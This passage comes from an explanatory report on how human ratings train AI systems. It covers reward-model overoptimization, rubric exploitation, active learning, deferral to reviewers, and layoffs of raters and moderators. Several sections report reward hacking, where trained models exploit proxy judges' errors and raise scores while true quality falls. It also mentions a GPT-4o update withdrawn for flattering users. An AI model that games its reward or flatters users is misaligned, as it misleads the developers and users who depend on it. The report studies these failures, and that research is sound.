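Here α sets how fast quality improves at first and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. Their values depend on the method and on the size and training data of the proxy. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gains would be:

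| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True gain (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 100 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 1,400, even though the chosen answer has a higher proxy score. A developer who looked only at the proxy score would see steady improvement.

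For true quality to fall, the proxy must make systematic errors, for example by overrating unusual answers that were rare in its training data. Random errors alone cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise have the same normal distribution, then true quality still rises, on average by half as much as the proxy score.

More comparisons and larger proxies improved the results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a penalty like InstructGPT's had much the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point, but did not produce better answers at a given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

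Overoptimization also occurs in methods that tune a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that much the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward model's accuracy in ranking the best answers matters most. This makes sense because a well-trained model produces few bad answers, so a reward model that is good only at spotting those can do little to improve it. Such a reward model might still score well in an ordinary accuracy test.

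#### How much more ratings would help

Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not find a clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true gain can be at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, M is the number of comparisons, K is the divergence that the developer allows, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, further optimisation cannot raise this limit, but it can still exploit the reward model's errors. A developer with few comparisons should therefore stop sooner.

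They tested this with the number of comparisons, M, ranging from 600 to 300,000, again labelled by a large reward model. A curve in √(log M) fitted the best true gain very well (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy), but a curve in log M fitted almost equally well (0.990). If the gain were proportional to √(log M), doubling M from 300,000 to 600,000 would raise it by less than 3%.

The result applies to improving one fixed starting model with comparisons chosen without knowing anything about their quality. It doesn't measure how much a developer could gain from well-chosen comparisons or from ratings of a newer model's outputs, so it may not be a good reason to stop paying raters once a dataset is large. Aouad and colleagues also haven't yet tested the rule on human preferences.

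### Rubrics can be exploited too

A rubric tells the AI judge what to look for, which might make the judge harder to fool. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. The judge was the cheap GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three frontier models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

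At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% over training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini had lost a quarter of its gain by the end of training, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

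Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it left the required point unstated, or when it was merely on the right topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that a judge could give a high score for a criterion when the answer left out the required information altogether. The paper proposes subtracting credit given despite such omissions from the reward.

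Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no second judge. They give the model the rubric, have it write answers, and then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. While that likelihood rises, the model is still learning to meet the rubric's criteria. With the cheap judge, the likelihood stopped rising midway through training, close to when the panel's scores peaked, although the training reward continued to climb. A developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training, but not to check whether the rubric has the right criteria.

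That mattered even with the stronger judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges asked for an overall opinion without the rubric preferred the version from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Adding up points can cause this by itself. A rubric for a question about a child's fever might give 5 points for listing the signs that need urgent care and 2 points each for four smaller pieces of advice. An answer with the urgent signs and one smaller item would score 7 out of 13, while one that omits the urgent signs but includes all four smaller items would score 8. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this kind of trade-off in practice. Training made answers cover more of the criteria, but they became less appropriate than the untrained model's answers when judged by physicians' criteria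 kept out of training. The paper's remedy is to group criteria that must all be met, so that minor points cannot make up for a serious omission.

Another approach, from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), scores each answer on only a sample of the criteria, so that the model cannot rely on a fixed list. Rubric training can also raise scores from judges that have no access to the rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a question-answering system trained with criteria derived from subject experts. Such judges rated its answers slightly higher than those of a system trained without the rubric. On a scale from 0 to 1, one judge's average rose from 0.637 to 0.648 in one setting and from 0.644 to 0.654 in another.

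In most of these experiments, a model or a panel of models served as the measure of true quality. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders tend to agree with each other. This supports their results on average, though models may share errors that such a check would miss. The problem has also affected real users, most visibly in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered them.

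### The GlobalLogic raters

People whose ratings train these systems have reason to wonder whether they are making themselves unnecessary. GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns, supplies workers who rate, rewrite and test answers from Google's Gemini and AI Overviews. Fraizer (2025) describes a former elementary school worker who joined the first group of 25 "super raters" in 2023. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) reports that the programme recruited people with advanced degrees in particular fields, including writers and teachers, and grew to as many as 2,000 people.

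In August 2025, more than 200 contractors on Google's AI projects lost their jobs without warning, most of them at GlobalLogic. WIRED reported that internal documents suggested GlobalLogic was training an AI system that could take over the rating. If so, GlobalLogic was distilling the raters' own judgments into the system, as some of them feared.

The company gave one worker, Andrew Lauzon, a different explanation, citing a "ramp-down on the project". Many workers blamed the layoffs on their complaints about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic paid its direct hires $28 to $32 an hour, while people hired through subcontractors got $18 to $22 for the same work. Workers had tried to form a union, and at least two filed complaints of retaliation with the US National Labor Relations Board. In February, well before the layoffs, Fortune (2025) reported that the Alphabet Workers Union had accused GlobalLogic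 of restricting talk about wages and firing someone who started such conversations.

Google spokesperson Courtenay Mencini replied that the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their employment and working conditions. She added that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. In the statement Goreja quotes, she does not address automated rating. GlobalLogic had not commented.

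These explanations could all be partly true. A company might need fewer raters because of automation and then choose to dismiss the ones who complained. But the evidence that AI caused the layoffs is weak. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* points out that outsiders don't know whether the automatic rater was good enough to take over. According to HR Grapevine (2025), employees also told WIRED that GlobalLogic regularly cut staff while hiring new people, which would be odd if software were simply replacing them. All these accounts of the layoffs draw on WIRED's reporting, so their agreement is little extra evidence. Figures on how much human rating Google bought before and after August would be much more informative.

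Other companies have changed whom they hire. Tom's Hardware reports that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, laid off more than 500 data annotators, about a third of the team, apparently to shift towards specialists. This would fit methods that need fewer ratings of ordinary answers and more expert criteria. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes similar expert work by Bettina Blass, a German journalist who spent a year and a half writing rules for a tool that turns press releases into news articles.

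The fear of replacement extends beyond GlobalLogic. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. It found that 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% believed they were training it to replace other people's. These are beliefs from a small survey by organisations that campaign for workers. The answers about working conditions may matter more for the quality of the data. 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for, and more than half of those with a time estimate for each task said it was often too short to do the work accurately.

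## Choosing which cases a person still sees

An organisation with fewer raters or reviewers has to choose which cases they see. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. That is 4 million posts per reviewer per month, so software has to choose nearly everything a reviewer looks at. Active learning chooses cases whose labels would be most useful for training, while deferral chooses cases that people would decide better than the software. Both tend to pick cases the model is unsure about, so people rarely see the mistakes it makes confidently.

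### Active learning

In active learning, the developer starts with a pool of unlabelled cases, picks some for people to label, retrains the model and picks again. According to *LLM on a Budget* (2025), the most common way to pick is uncertainty sampling, because it is simple and efficient. It selects the case whose most likely label has the lowest probability. For a yes-or-no label, that is the case where the probability of "yes" is closest to 50%.

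A single model can be a poor judge of its own doubt, so some developers train several and look for cases on which they disagree. *Applying LLMs to Active Learning* (2025) describes a committee of four classifiers. It averages their probabilities and picks the cases where the average has the highest entropy,

H = −Σ p̄ⱼ log p̄ⱼ,

where p̄ⱼ is the average probability of label j. With two labels, entropy is 0 when the average is certain and about 0.69 when it is 50–50. The table applies this to three invented posts. Its last column subtracts the average entropy of the four separate predictions, which leaves only the disagreement between the models. BALD, one of the uncertainty methods that *ADROIT* (2025) describes, uses the same kind of quantity.

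| Post | Probability of being harmful, by model | Average | Entropy of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1%, 2%, 1%, 2% | 1.5% | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| B | 45%, 50%, 50%, 55% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.003 |
| C | 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.43 |

Entropy alone ranks posts B and C equally. But a label for C would show which models are wrong, while a label for B might only decide a borderline case. Neither measure would select post A, even if it is harmful and all four models have made the same mistake.

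Picking only uncertain cases can also fill a batch with near-copies of one confusing message. Diversity sampling avoids this by choosing cases that differ from each other. One method, Coreset, repeatedly adds the case farthest from everything already chosen. *ALTO* (2026), a project that labelled gender-based online abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili, chose its first 50 or 100 texts in each language for diversity alone, then used uncertainty to help choose later batches. It ended with roughly 1,000 texts per language.

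In theory, active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. MIT's course notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* give a simple case in which the error rate after n labels falls like 2⁻ⁿ with active learning and like 1/n with random sampling. Reaching 1% error would take about 7 labels with active learning and 100 with random sampling. Real data are messier. Retraining a large model after every label is also too expensive, so developers usually choose examples in batches. Still, when *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the methods on one category of text, uncertainty sampling reached higher accuracy with fewer labels than either diversity or random sampling.

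### Google's ad-safety classifiers

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google used active learning to train classifiers that detect unsafe ads. Fewer than 1% of ads in normal traffic are clickbait, so reviewing a random sample would waste most of an expert's time. Instead, a language model first labels a large set of ads, for example as clickbait or benign, and software clusters the ads with each label separately. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the software finds pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs, it favours those that cover more of the range of ads.

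The developers randomly split the experts' labels into a set for tuning the model and a set for testing it. They then repeat the process until the model agrees with the experts as closely as the experts agree with each other, or stops improving.

They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each call 5% of ads clickbait. If they chose those ads at random, they would still agree 90.5% of the time, so actual agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47.

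Krause and Chang tuned two small Gemini models on an easier and a harder task. The selected sets contained 400 to 450 tuning labels and roughly 250 test labels for the easier task, and about 250 tuning labels and roughly 150 test labels for the harder one. For comparison, Krause and Chang also tuned each model on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Kappa with experts, crowd labels | Kappa with experts, selected expert labels | Kappa between experts |
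|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

With a few hundred labels, the larger model improved a great deal and the smaller one did about as well as before. That is 220 to 400 times fewer labels. The 10,000 in the title is the reduction for larger models that Google has in production.

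The experiment changed both who labelled the ads and which ads they labelled, so it does not show how much of the gain came from selection. The crowdworkers' labels had a kappa of only 0.59 with the experts' on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, so better labels alone might explain much of the improvement. The test labels also came from the confusing pairs, so the results do not show how well the models handle ordinary ads, or how often they confidently pass a bad one.

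### When to hand over a case

The simplest rule for deferral, which goes back to work by Chow in 1970, gives every handover the same penalty, c. If the penalty for a wrong decision is 1, the software should decide only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. With c = 0.1, it decides the cases where its confidence is at least 90% and hands over the rest, regardless of who will review them.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, take the reviewer's accuracy into account. If all errors cost the same, the software should hand over case x when

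maxᵧ P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x),

where Y is the correct label and M is the person's answer. The left side is the chance that the software's best guess is right, and the right side is the chance that the person is right. If a review costs c, the person must be better than the software by at least c.

Suppose a classifier is 80% confident about each of two posts, and a review counts as 0.05 of an error. One post is in the reviewer's first language, in which they judge 95% of posts correctly. The other is full of gaming slang, and they judge only 70% of such posts correctly. The software should hand over the first post and decide the second itself. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.1, it would hand over both.

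Learning to defer means training a model to make this comparison. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the labels the model can choose. On each example, training rewards the model for giving the correct label a high probability, and also for deferring if the person got that example right. A small model can therefore defer in the areas where the person is strongest and use its capacity for the rest.

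Training a classifier together with the rule that decides which cases go to a person can improve decisions without saving the person any work. In a test on photographs, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a person who was right about 95% of the time, based on real people's answers. Their method reached 96.3% accuracy and handed over 48% of the photographs. A method that trained the classifier separately and then compared its confidence with the person's reached 95.1% and handed over 21%.

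Deferral can also make decisions more unfair than either the person or the software would alone. In a test on tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a classifier and a simulated reviewer wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for the reviewer, who was equally accurate on both groups. When the method based on comparing confidence combined them, the gap rose to 0.45, which could not have been predicted by checking each separately.

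Learning to defer requires both the person's answer and the correct one, but a correction log usually contains only the person's. If the developer treats that answer as correct, the person appears never to make mistakes. The only remaining penalty for deferring is then the review itself, and when that penalty is fixed, the method reduces to Chow's rule. To learn where a reviewer makes mistakes, the developer needs correct answers from another source.

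Reviewers also have limited time and a queue of cases. According to Lykouris and Weng, the usual practice in content moderation is to remove posts whose expected harm is above a high threshold, keep those below a low one, and send the rest to people. This works well if all kinds of posts are equally unpredictable, but they often aren't.

Suppose a satirical post is equally likely to do one unit of harm or one unit of good. Whether the software keeps or removes such posts, the average loss is 0.5 units. Now suppose 10% of posts giving medical advice do 20 units of harm and the rest do 5 units of good. Keeping them loses 2 units on average and removing them loses 4.5, so the software should keep them. Human review of a medical post would still avoid an average loss of 2 units, four times as much as review of a satirical one. But the medical post's expected net harm is far below zero, so the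 usual thresholds would probably pass it without review.

Lykouris and Weng's rule compares the loss a review would prevent with the delay it would cause, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, the rule did much better than rules that ignored the queue. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends deferral to systems that choose among several experts, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that hand cases to experts with limited time.

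### The errors nobody sees

In an invented example, a system handles 100,000 items. People review the 5,000 it is least certain about and correct every error they find.

| Items | Number | Errors | Error rate | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Passed automatically | 95,000 | 950 | 1% | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,950 | 1.95% | 1,000 |

This is a good use of the reviewers' time. If they had checked 5,000 items at random, they would have found about 98 errors. But nearly half of the system's errors, 950 of them, never reach a person, so they never enter the training data as corrections. Retraining on the corrections could therefore leave reviewers with almost nothing to fix while the system keeps making these confident errors.

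In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, reviewers saw every error but could not recognise some of them. Here they might recognise all 950 errors immediately, but no one shows them these errors, so neither better training for reviewers nor planting known errors in their queue would help.

A 1% error rate might be consistent with the model's confidence scores. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, point out that some confident predictions are expected to be wrong, and that a model is overconfident only if it makes more errors than its scores imply. If the model's average confidence on the 95,000 items is 99%, a 1% error rate, or 950 errors, is expected. If its average confidence is 99.8%, only 190 errors are expected, and the other 760 are evidence of a fault. The organisation cannot tell whether the model is overconfident without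 checking some of those items. Even errors at the expected rate can matter a lot if they mostly affect one group of people.

### Selective labels and bail

Researchers studied this problem in court decisions before it became common in AI review. A court finds out whether a defendant will come back only if the judge releases them on bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains that this makes it hard to compare a predictive model with the judge, because the released defendants are not a random sample. The judge may also have noticed something that is not in the written record, such as how the defendant behaved in court.

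The paper's solution, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 10 the model rates riskiest, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. They know what happened to everyone in both groups because all of them were released. The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar defendants, which is plausible where courts assign cases more or less at random.

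A platform that has always used one confidence threshold has no lenient judge to learn from. It does know exactly why each item went to a person, so it doesn't have to account for a judge acting on something the data doesn't record. But exact estimates also require what *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calls strict overlap, meaning that every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label. Statisticians can compensate for rare labels by giving them more weight, but items above the threshold never get labels.

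Another approach is to fill in the missing labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes doing this where experts consistently make the same decision, assuming they are right. This may be reasonable for skilled experts who see every case. If a developer made the same assumption about a confident classifier, all 950 errors in the example would enter the training data as correct answers. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the underlying difficulty as evaluating a new system with data collected under the old one.

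### Searching for confident errors

Confident errors often have a shared cause. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, imagine a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. It could learn to tell them apart by colour alone, and would then confidently call a white dog a cat. The paper calls such errors "unknown unknowns". Active learning can find only errors made with low confidence, which the paper calls "known unknowns".

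Their method searches for clusters of errors among the confident predictions. It groups cases with similar features and confidence, and a person labels one case from each group. It then keeps choosing groups where people have found errors or have labeled very few cases. As people find the errors in a group, fewer remain, so the method gives less weight to older results.

In the 100,000-item example, random checks of the 95,000 passed items would find one error per 100 reviews. If half of the 950 errors involved one slang term that appeared in 2,000 posts, checking those posts would find about one error per four reviews. But the search must first find that group. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that if errors do not cluster, or if the recorded features cannot distinguish the clusters, no method can do better than searching blindly.

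People can also use their own knowledge to guess what a model will get wrong. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) describes how Attenberg and colleagues turned this into a game in 2015. In later work by Vandenhof, software summarised a model's confident predictions as simple rules, and crowdworkers looked for counterexamples. A crowdworker who reads "white animals are cats" can think of a white dog without seeing the model's data. This is a very different job from clearing a queue, and it makes better use of knowledge the model lacks.

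### Reviewing only the ambiguous cases

Reviewers who once checked everything had many easy decisions between the hard ones. In the 100,000-item example, the error rate rises from one in 51 items to one in five, and the queue contains only items the software flagged as difficult. Each decision is likely to take longer, so a target set for the old mix of cases will be too high.

Agreement between reviewers can also fall because the cases they see are harder, even if the reviewers are as good as before. Suppose two reviewers agree on 99% of clear cases and 75% of ambiguous ones. If 95% of cases are clear, they agree 97.8% of the time overall. Once software handles the clear cases, they agree 75% of the time. A manager who does not know why might blame the reviewers. Kappa would not solve this, because it corrects for chance agreement but not for the difficulty of the cases.

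Low agreement also means worse training data. If two equally accurate reviewers make independent errors on a yes-or-no question and agree 75% of the time, each is right about 85% of the time. In a queue of 5,000 cases, about 730 verdicts would be wrong. Having two people judge each case would catch many of these mistakes, but it would double the number of reviews and still leave disagreements to settle.

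Google's experts reached kappas of 0.78 and 0.81 on ads chosen because they confused the model, which suggests that low agreement is not inevitable. Krause and Chang do not report how well the same experts agreed on ordinary ads, so it is unclear how much choosing confusing ads lowered agreement. A case that confuses a model may be obvious to a person, as with the white dog. Reviewing becomes much harder once the model is good, because a larger share of the remaining cases are ambiguous to people too.

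Selection might spare reviewers some disturbing material, since software can remove an obvious video of a killing before anyone watches it. Suppose 3,000 of the 100,000 items are disturbing and software removes 2,500 of them with high confidence. Reviewers then see only 500 disturbing items, but those make up 10% of the queue, compared with 3% of all items. Reviewers as a group see much less disturbing material, but someone who still spends all day on the queue may see more than before.

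### Sending some cases at random

An organisation can give every item a chance of human review, however confident the model is. Pinterest already has reviewers check a sample of the posts that its filters pass. In the 100,000-item example, suppose each of the 95,000 confident items has a 1 in 95 chance of going to a reviewer. Reviewers would see about 1,000 of them and find about 10 errors. Each error found represents 95, so the organisation would estimate 950 errors among the confident items, though with a sample this small the estimate would typically be off by about 300.

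Adding those 1,000 random reviews to the existing 5,000 increases the organisation's review work by 20%. If it instead drops 1,000 uncertain items to make room, and those have the same error rate as the rest of the queue, it misses 200 more errors and catches only 10 in return. Dropping the least uncertain items would probably let fewer errors through. Random review is a poor way to catch errors, but it is useful for measuring errors that would otherwise remain unknown.

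The measurement also depends on accurate reviewers. If they wrongly reject 1% of the correct items in the random sample, they will report about 10 false errors alongside the 10 real ones, and the estimate will double to about 1,900. A second review of the flagged items would take little time, because there would be only about 20.

Lykouris and Weng criticise reserving some reviewers for separate labelling, because those reviewers cannot help when the main queue gets busy. Their system instead keeps a single priority place in the queue for a post whose label would help it learn whether to keep or remove similar posts. This uses human time efficiently, but it depends on the software detecting which kinds of posts it classifies poorly. If a classifier is confidently wrong about white dogs, the system would not give a post showing one the priority place, so some purely random checks are still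 worthwhile. Their model also assumes that reviewers always judge a post's harm correctly.

Random checks are also much easier to justify in content moderation than in court. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that in some settings a decision-maker can obtain missing labels by choosing decisions that produce them. To do this, a judge would have to release people they consider dangerous, while a platform only has to pay someone to look at a post. Reviewers can also use the few errors these checks find to look for more. If four of the ten errors involve the same slang term, reviewers can check the other posts that contain it.

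## Content moderation: from moderators' decisions to AI enforcement

Social media companies have for years trained software on the decisions of moderators, the reviewers who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Some companies are now replacing moderators with software. The moderators' work produces several kinds of training data, which are easiest to see by following one post.

### One post's route through a platform

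Suppose a woman receives a message containing a slur and posts a screenshot of it with a caption asking people to report the sender. The platform bans slurs used as attacks, but it lets users quote a slur to condemn it.

Software checks a post first. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual tools, which include keyword filters, matching against known banned material, and classifiers that learn from human labels. On large platforms, the classifier's confidence or an estimate of severity then determines whether software acts alone or a person reviews the post. Users can also report posts. According to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*, Meta employs thousands of contractors whose work includes reviewing what its AI systems and users flag.

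Suppose the classifier gives the post an 80% probability of being an attack, and the platform removes posts automatically only when that probability is above 95%. The post goes to a moderator, who sees the slur, overlooks the caption and removes the post. The woman appeals, and a second moderator reads the caption and restores the post.

| Stage | What a person does | What the decision can become |
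|---|---|---|
| Report | A user flags the post | A reason to review it |
| First review | A moderator removes it | A training label, in this case a wrong one |
| Appeal | A second moderator restores it | A corrected training label |
| Escalation | A policy specialist decides how to treat slurs in screenshots | A clarification of the policy |
| Quality check | Experts agree on the right answer | A golden-set item |

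Without the appeal, the training data would contain only the first moderator's mistake. If the classifier's confidence had been 96%, no moderator would have seen the post before the appeal, so the second moderator's ruling would have been the only human decision.

Moderators' labels also contain limited human judgment. Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that companies mostly don't let frontline moderators use discretion. Companies write black-and-white rules so that different moderators reach the same decision, which also makes those decisions easier for a model to predict. A label therefore records how a moderator applied the rule, even if they thought the result was absurd. If the rule is bad, thousands of consistent labels will teach a classifier to enforce it reliably.

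### OpenAI's golden-set method

In August 2023 OpenAI proposed a way to automate moderation with far fewer human labels. The procedure in OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) works like this:

1. Policy experts write a rule and label a small golden set of examples.
2. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts examine the disagreements, ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, and clarify the rule where its wording is ambiguous.
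4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they are satisfied with the policy.
5. If they need to label posts on a large scale, developers can use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model.

For the woman's screenshot, the first draft of the rule might be "remove posts that contain a slur aimed at a person". The experts label the post as allowed, but GPT-4 labels it as a violation because the slur was aimed at her. The experts then add an exception for people who quote a slur aimed at them to report or condemn it, and GPT-4 allows the post on the next pass. This correction changes the rule that GPT-4 reads but not the model itself.

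OpenAI said the method cut the time needed to revise a policy from months to hours. It also leaves a written rule that moderators and users can read and dispute.

However, the experts keep testing the policy on the examples they used to improve it. Suppose GPT-4 at first disagrees with them on 30 of 200 posts, and on only 2 after they rewrite the policy several times. Some of that improvement will carry over to other posts, but some will come from clauses the experts wrote for these 200. On 200 new posts, GPT-4 might still disagree on 15. The experts would have to label new posts to find out. OpenAI's published steps do not include this, although it does recommend careful monitoring and validation.

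The smaller model in step 5 learns from GPT-4's labels, so it learns from human judgment only indirectly. If GPT-4 labels a million posts and gets 4% of them wrong, the training set will contain 40,000 wrong labels that no person has checked. The smaller model will probably learn any errors that follow a pattern, and comparing its answers with GPT-4's would not reveal them.

### Classifiers that read the policy

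An ordinary moderation classifier learns a fixed set of rules from its labels, so changing the policy requires collecting new labels and retraining. CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator) instead takes a written policy and a post as input and determines whether the post breaks that policy. It has 9 billion parameters, and its developers have released it for anyone to run.

Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE with a method they call Contradictory Example Training. The training data include posts that break one platform's rules but are acceptable under another's. A model that had only memorised that slurs are bad would get many of these examples wrong, so CoPE has to learn to apply the policy. Across seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, it was at least as accurate as the leading general models it was compared with, at about 1% of their size. It classifies a post in under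 a fifth of a second on one data-centre chip, which matters when a platform has to check billions of posts.

With a model like this, a platform that wants to allow quoted slurs can edit a sentence instead of paying moderators to relabel thousands of posts. People's work shifts from deciding cases to writing rules. That could be an improvement, since tired people working quickly can mislabel posts. But moderators also come across things the policy writers did not anticipate, such as a new insult or a group that has started using an old one affectionately. A classifier that follows the policy's plain meaning will keep applying it to such posts without flagging that the policy is outdated.

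The paper also reviews evidence that language models can be unreliable moderators. Small changes in a prompt's wording or arbitrary choices during training can change their decisions, and the models tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar material. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite earlier research that found automation moves human work to monitoring, appeals, explanations and policy changes. That doesn't mean platforms will keep enough people to do this work.

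### TikTok's moderators in Berlin

*Berlin's Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant* (Zimmermann and Davies, 2025) reports that TikTok's moderators in Berlin watched 800 to 1,000 videos a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about half a minute per video. At 900 videos a day and 220 working days a year, 150 moderators would make about 30 million decisions annually.

In July 2025 the trade union ver.di said that TikTok planned to close its Trust and Safety department in Berlin and part of the team that works with live streamers. The union put the losses at about 150 jobs. Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks large job cuts, lists 150 in Trust and Safety and 15 in TikTok Live. Staff went on strike on 23 July. The European Federation of Journalists' *Germany* quotes one of their slogans, "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!"

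TikTok said in a statement, quoted by Desmarais in *TikTok content moderators in Germany strike over AI taking their jobs*, that it was discussing a proposal to bring the team together in "fewer locations to streamline workflows and improve efficiency", and that it was investing $2 billion in trust and safety that year. This account and the union's could both be true, because a company can automate some work and move the rest. The union itself said that outside contractors would take over part of the work, so even by its account software was not replacing all 150 people.

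According to heise online's *Berlin*, ver.di also said that the staff had trained the AI that was now replacing them. This is probably true in a general sense, since platforms commonly train classifiers to predict moderators' decisions. But no public evidence shows how much the Berlin staff's decisions contributed compared with those of TikTok's moderators elsewhere. The works council, which represents employees, said that the system made dangerous mistakes because it did not understand context. As an example, the union said that the system repeatedly marked posts with rainbow flags as controversial or as hate speech. If so, the system had a serious fault, but a fair comparison with the moderators would also need their error rate on the same posts.

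The strikers did not save the jobs. Particle.news' *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set* reports that TikTok sent the dismissal letters and an arbitration committee set severance pay of at least €17,000, with more for long service, children or a disability. The strikers had asked for three years' salary. Ver.di ended its campaign without a collective agreement, and no later report suggests that TikTok has restored the jobs. In July 2026 the company announced plans to cut another 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from Australia's RMIT University, says that TikTok attributed those cuts to new technology and did not rule out further outsourcing.

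### Meta's move to language models

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced a much larger change on 19 March 2026. Meta (2026) said it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It would introduce each system only after that system had consistently done better than existing methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied moderators.

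Meta was already using language models to reduce the number of posts that human moderators reviewed. TechRound, citing Meta's integrity report for early 2025, reports that the models removed posts from the review queue when they were classified as harmless with high enough confidence. This saves a lot of dull work but creates selective labels, because moderators label only the posts left in the queue.

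The change then seems to have sped up. In late June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of human review requests. According to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), the newspaper also reported that Meta aimed to have AI do more than 90% of the review work for some, but not all, content formats by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources expected savings of billions of dollars a year, though Meta denied that cost was the reason.

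According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta's moderation models learned partly from moderators' past decisions on appeals, and so from people whose job was to correct Meta's enforcement. Those decisions are probably better training data than initial decisions, because the person deciding an appeal can read the user's explanation and knows that someone disputes the first decision.

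Some of the people who did this work have lost their jobs. RMIT reports that Meta ended a major contract in February 2026, which left more than 1,000 data annotators in Kenya without work. It also reports that 720 people at a moderation and AI-training contractor in Dublin were at risk of losing their jobs. Meta also announced about 8,000 job cuts among its own employees, as part of a shift to AI that went well beyond moderation.

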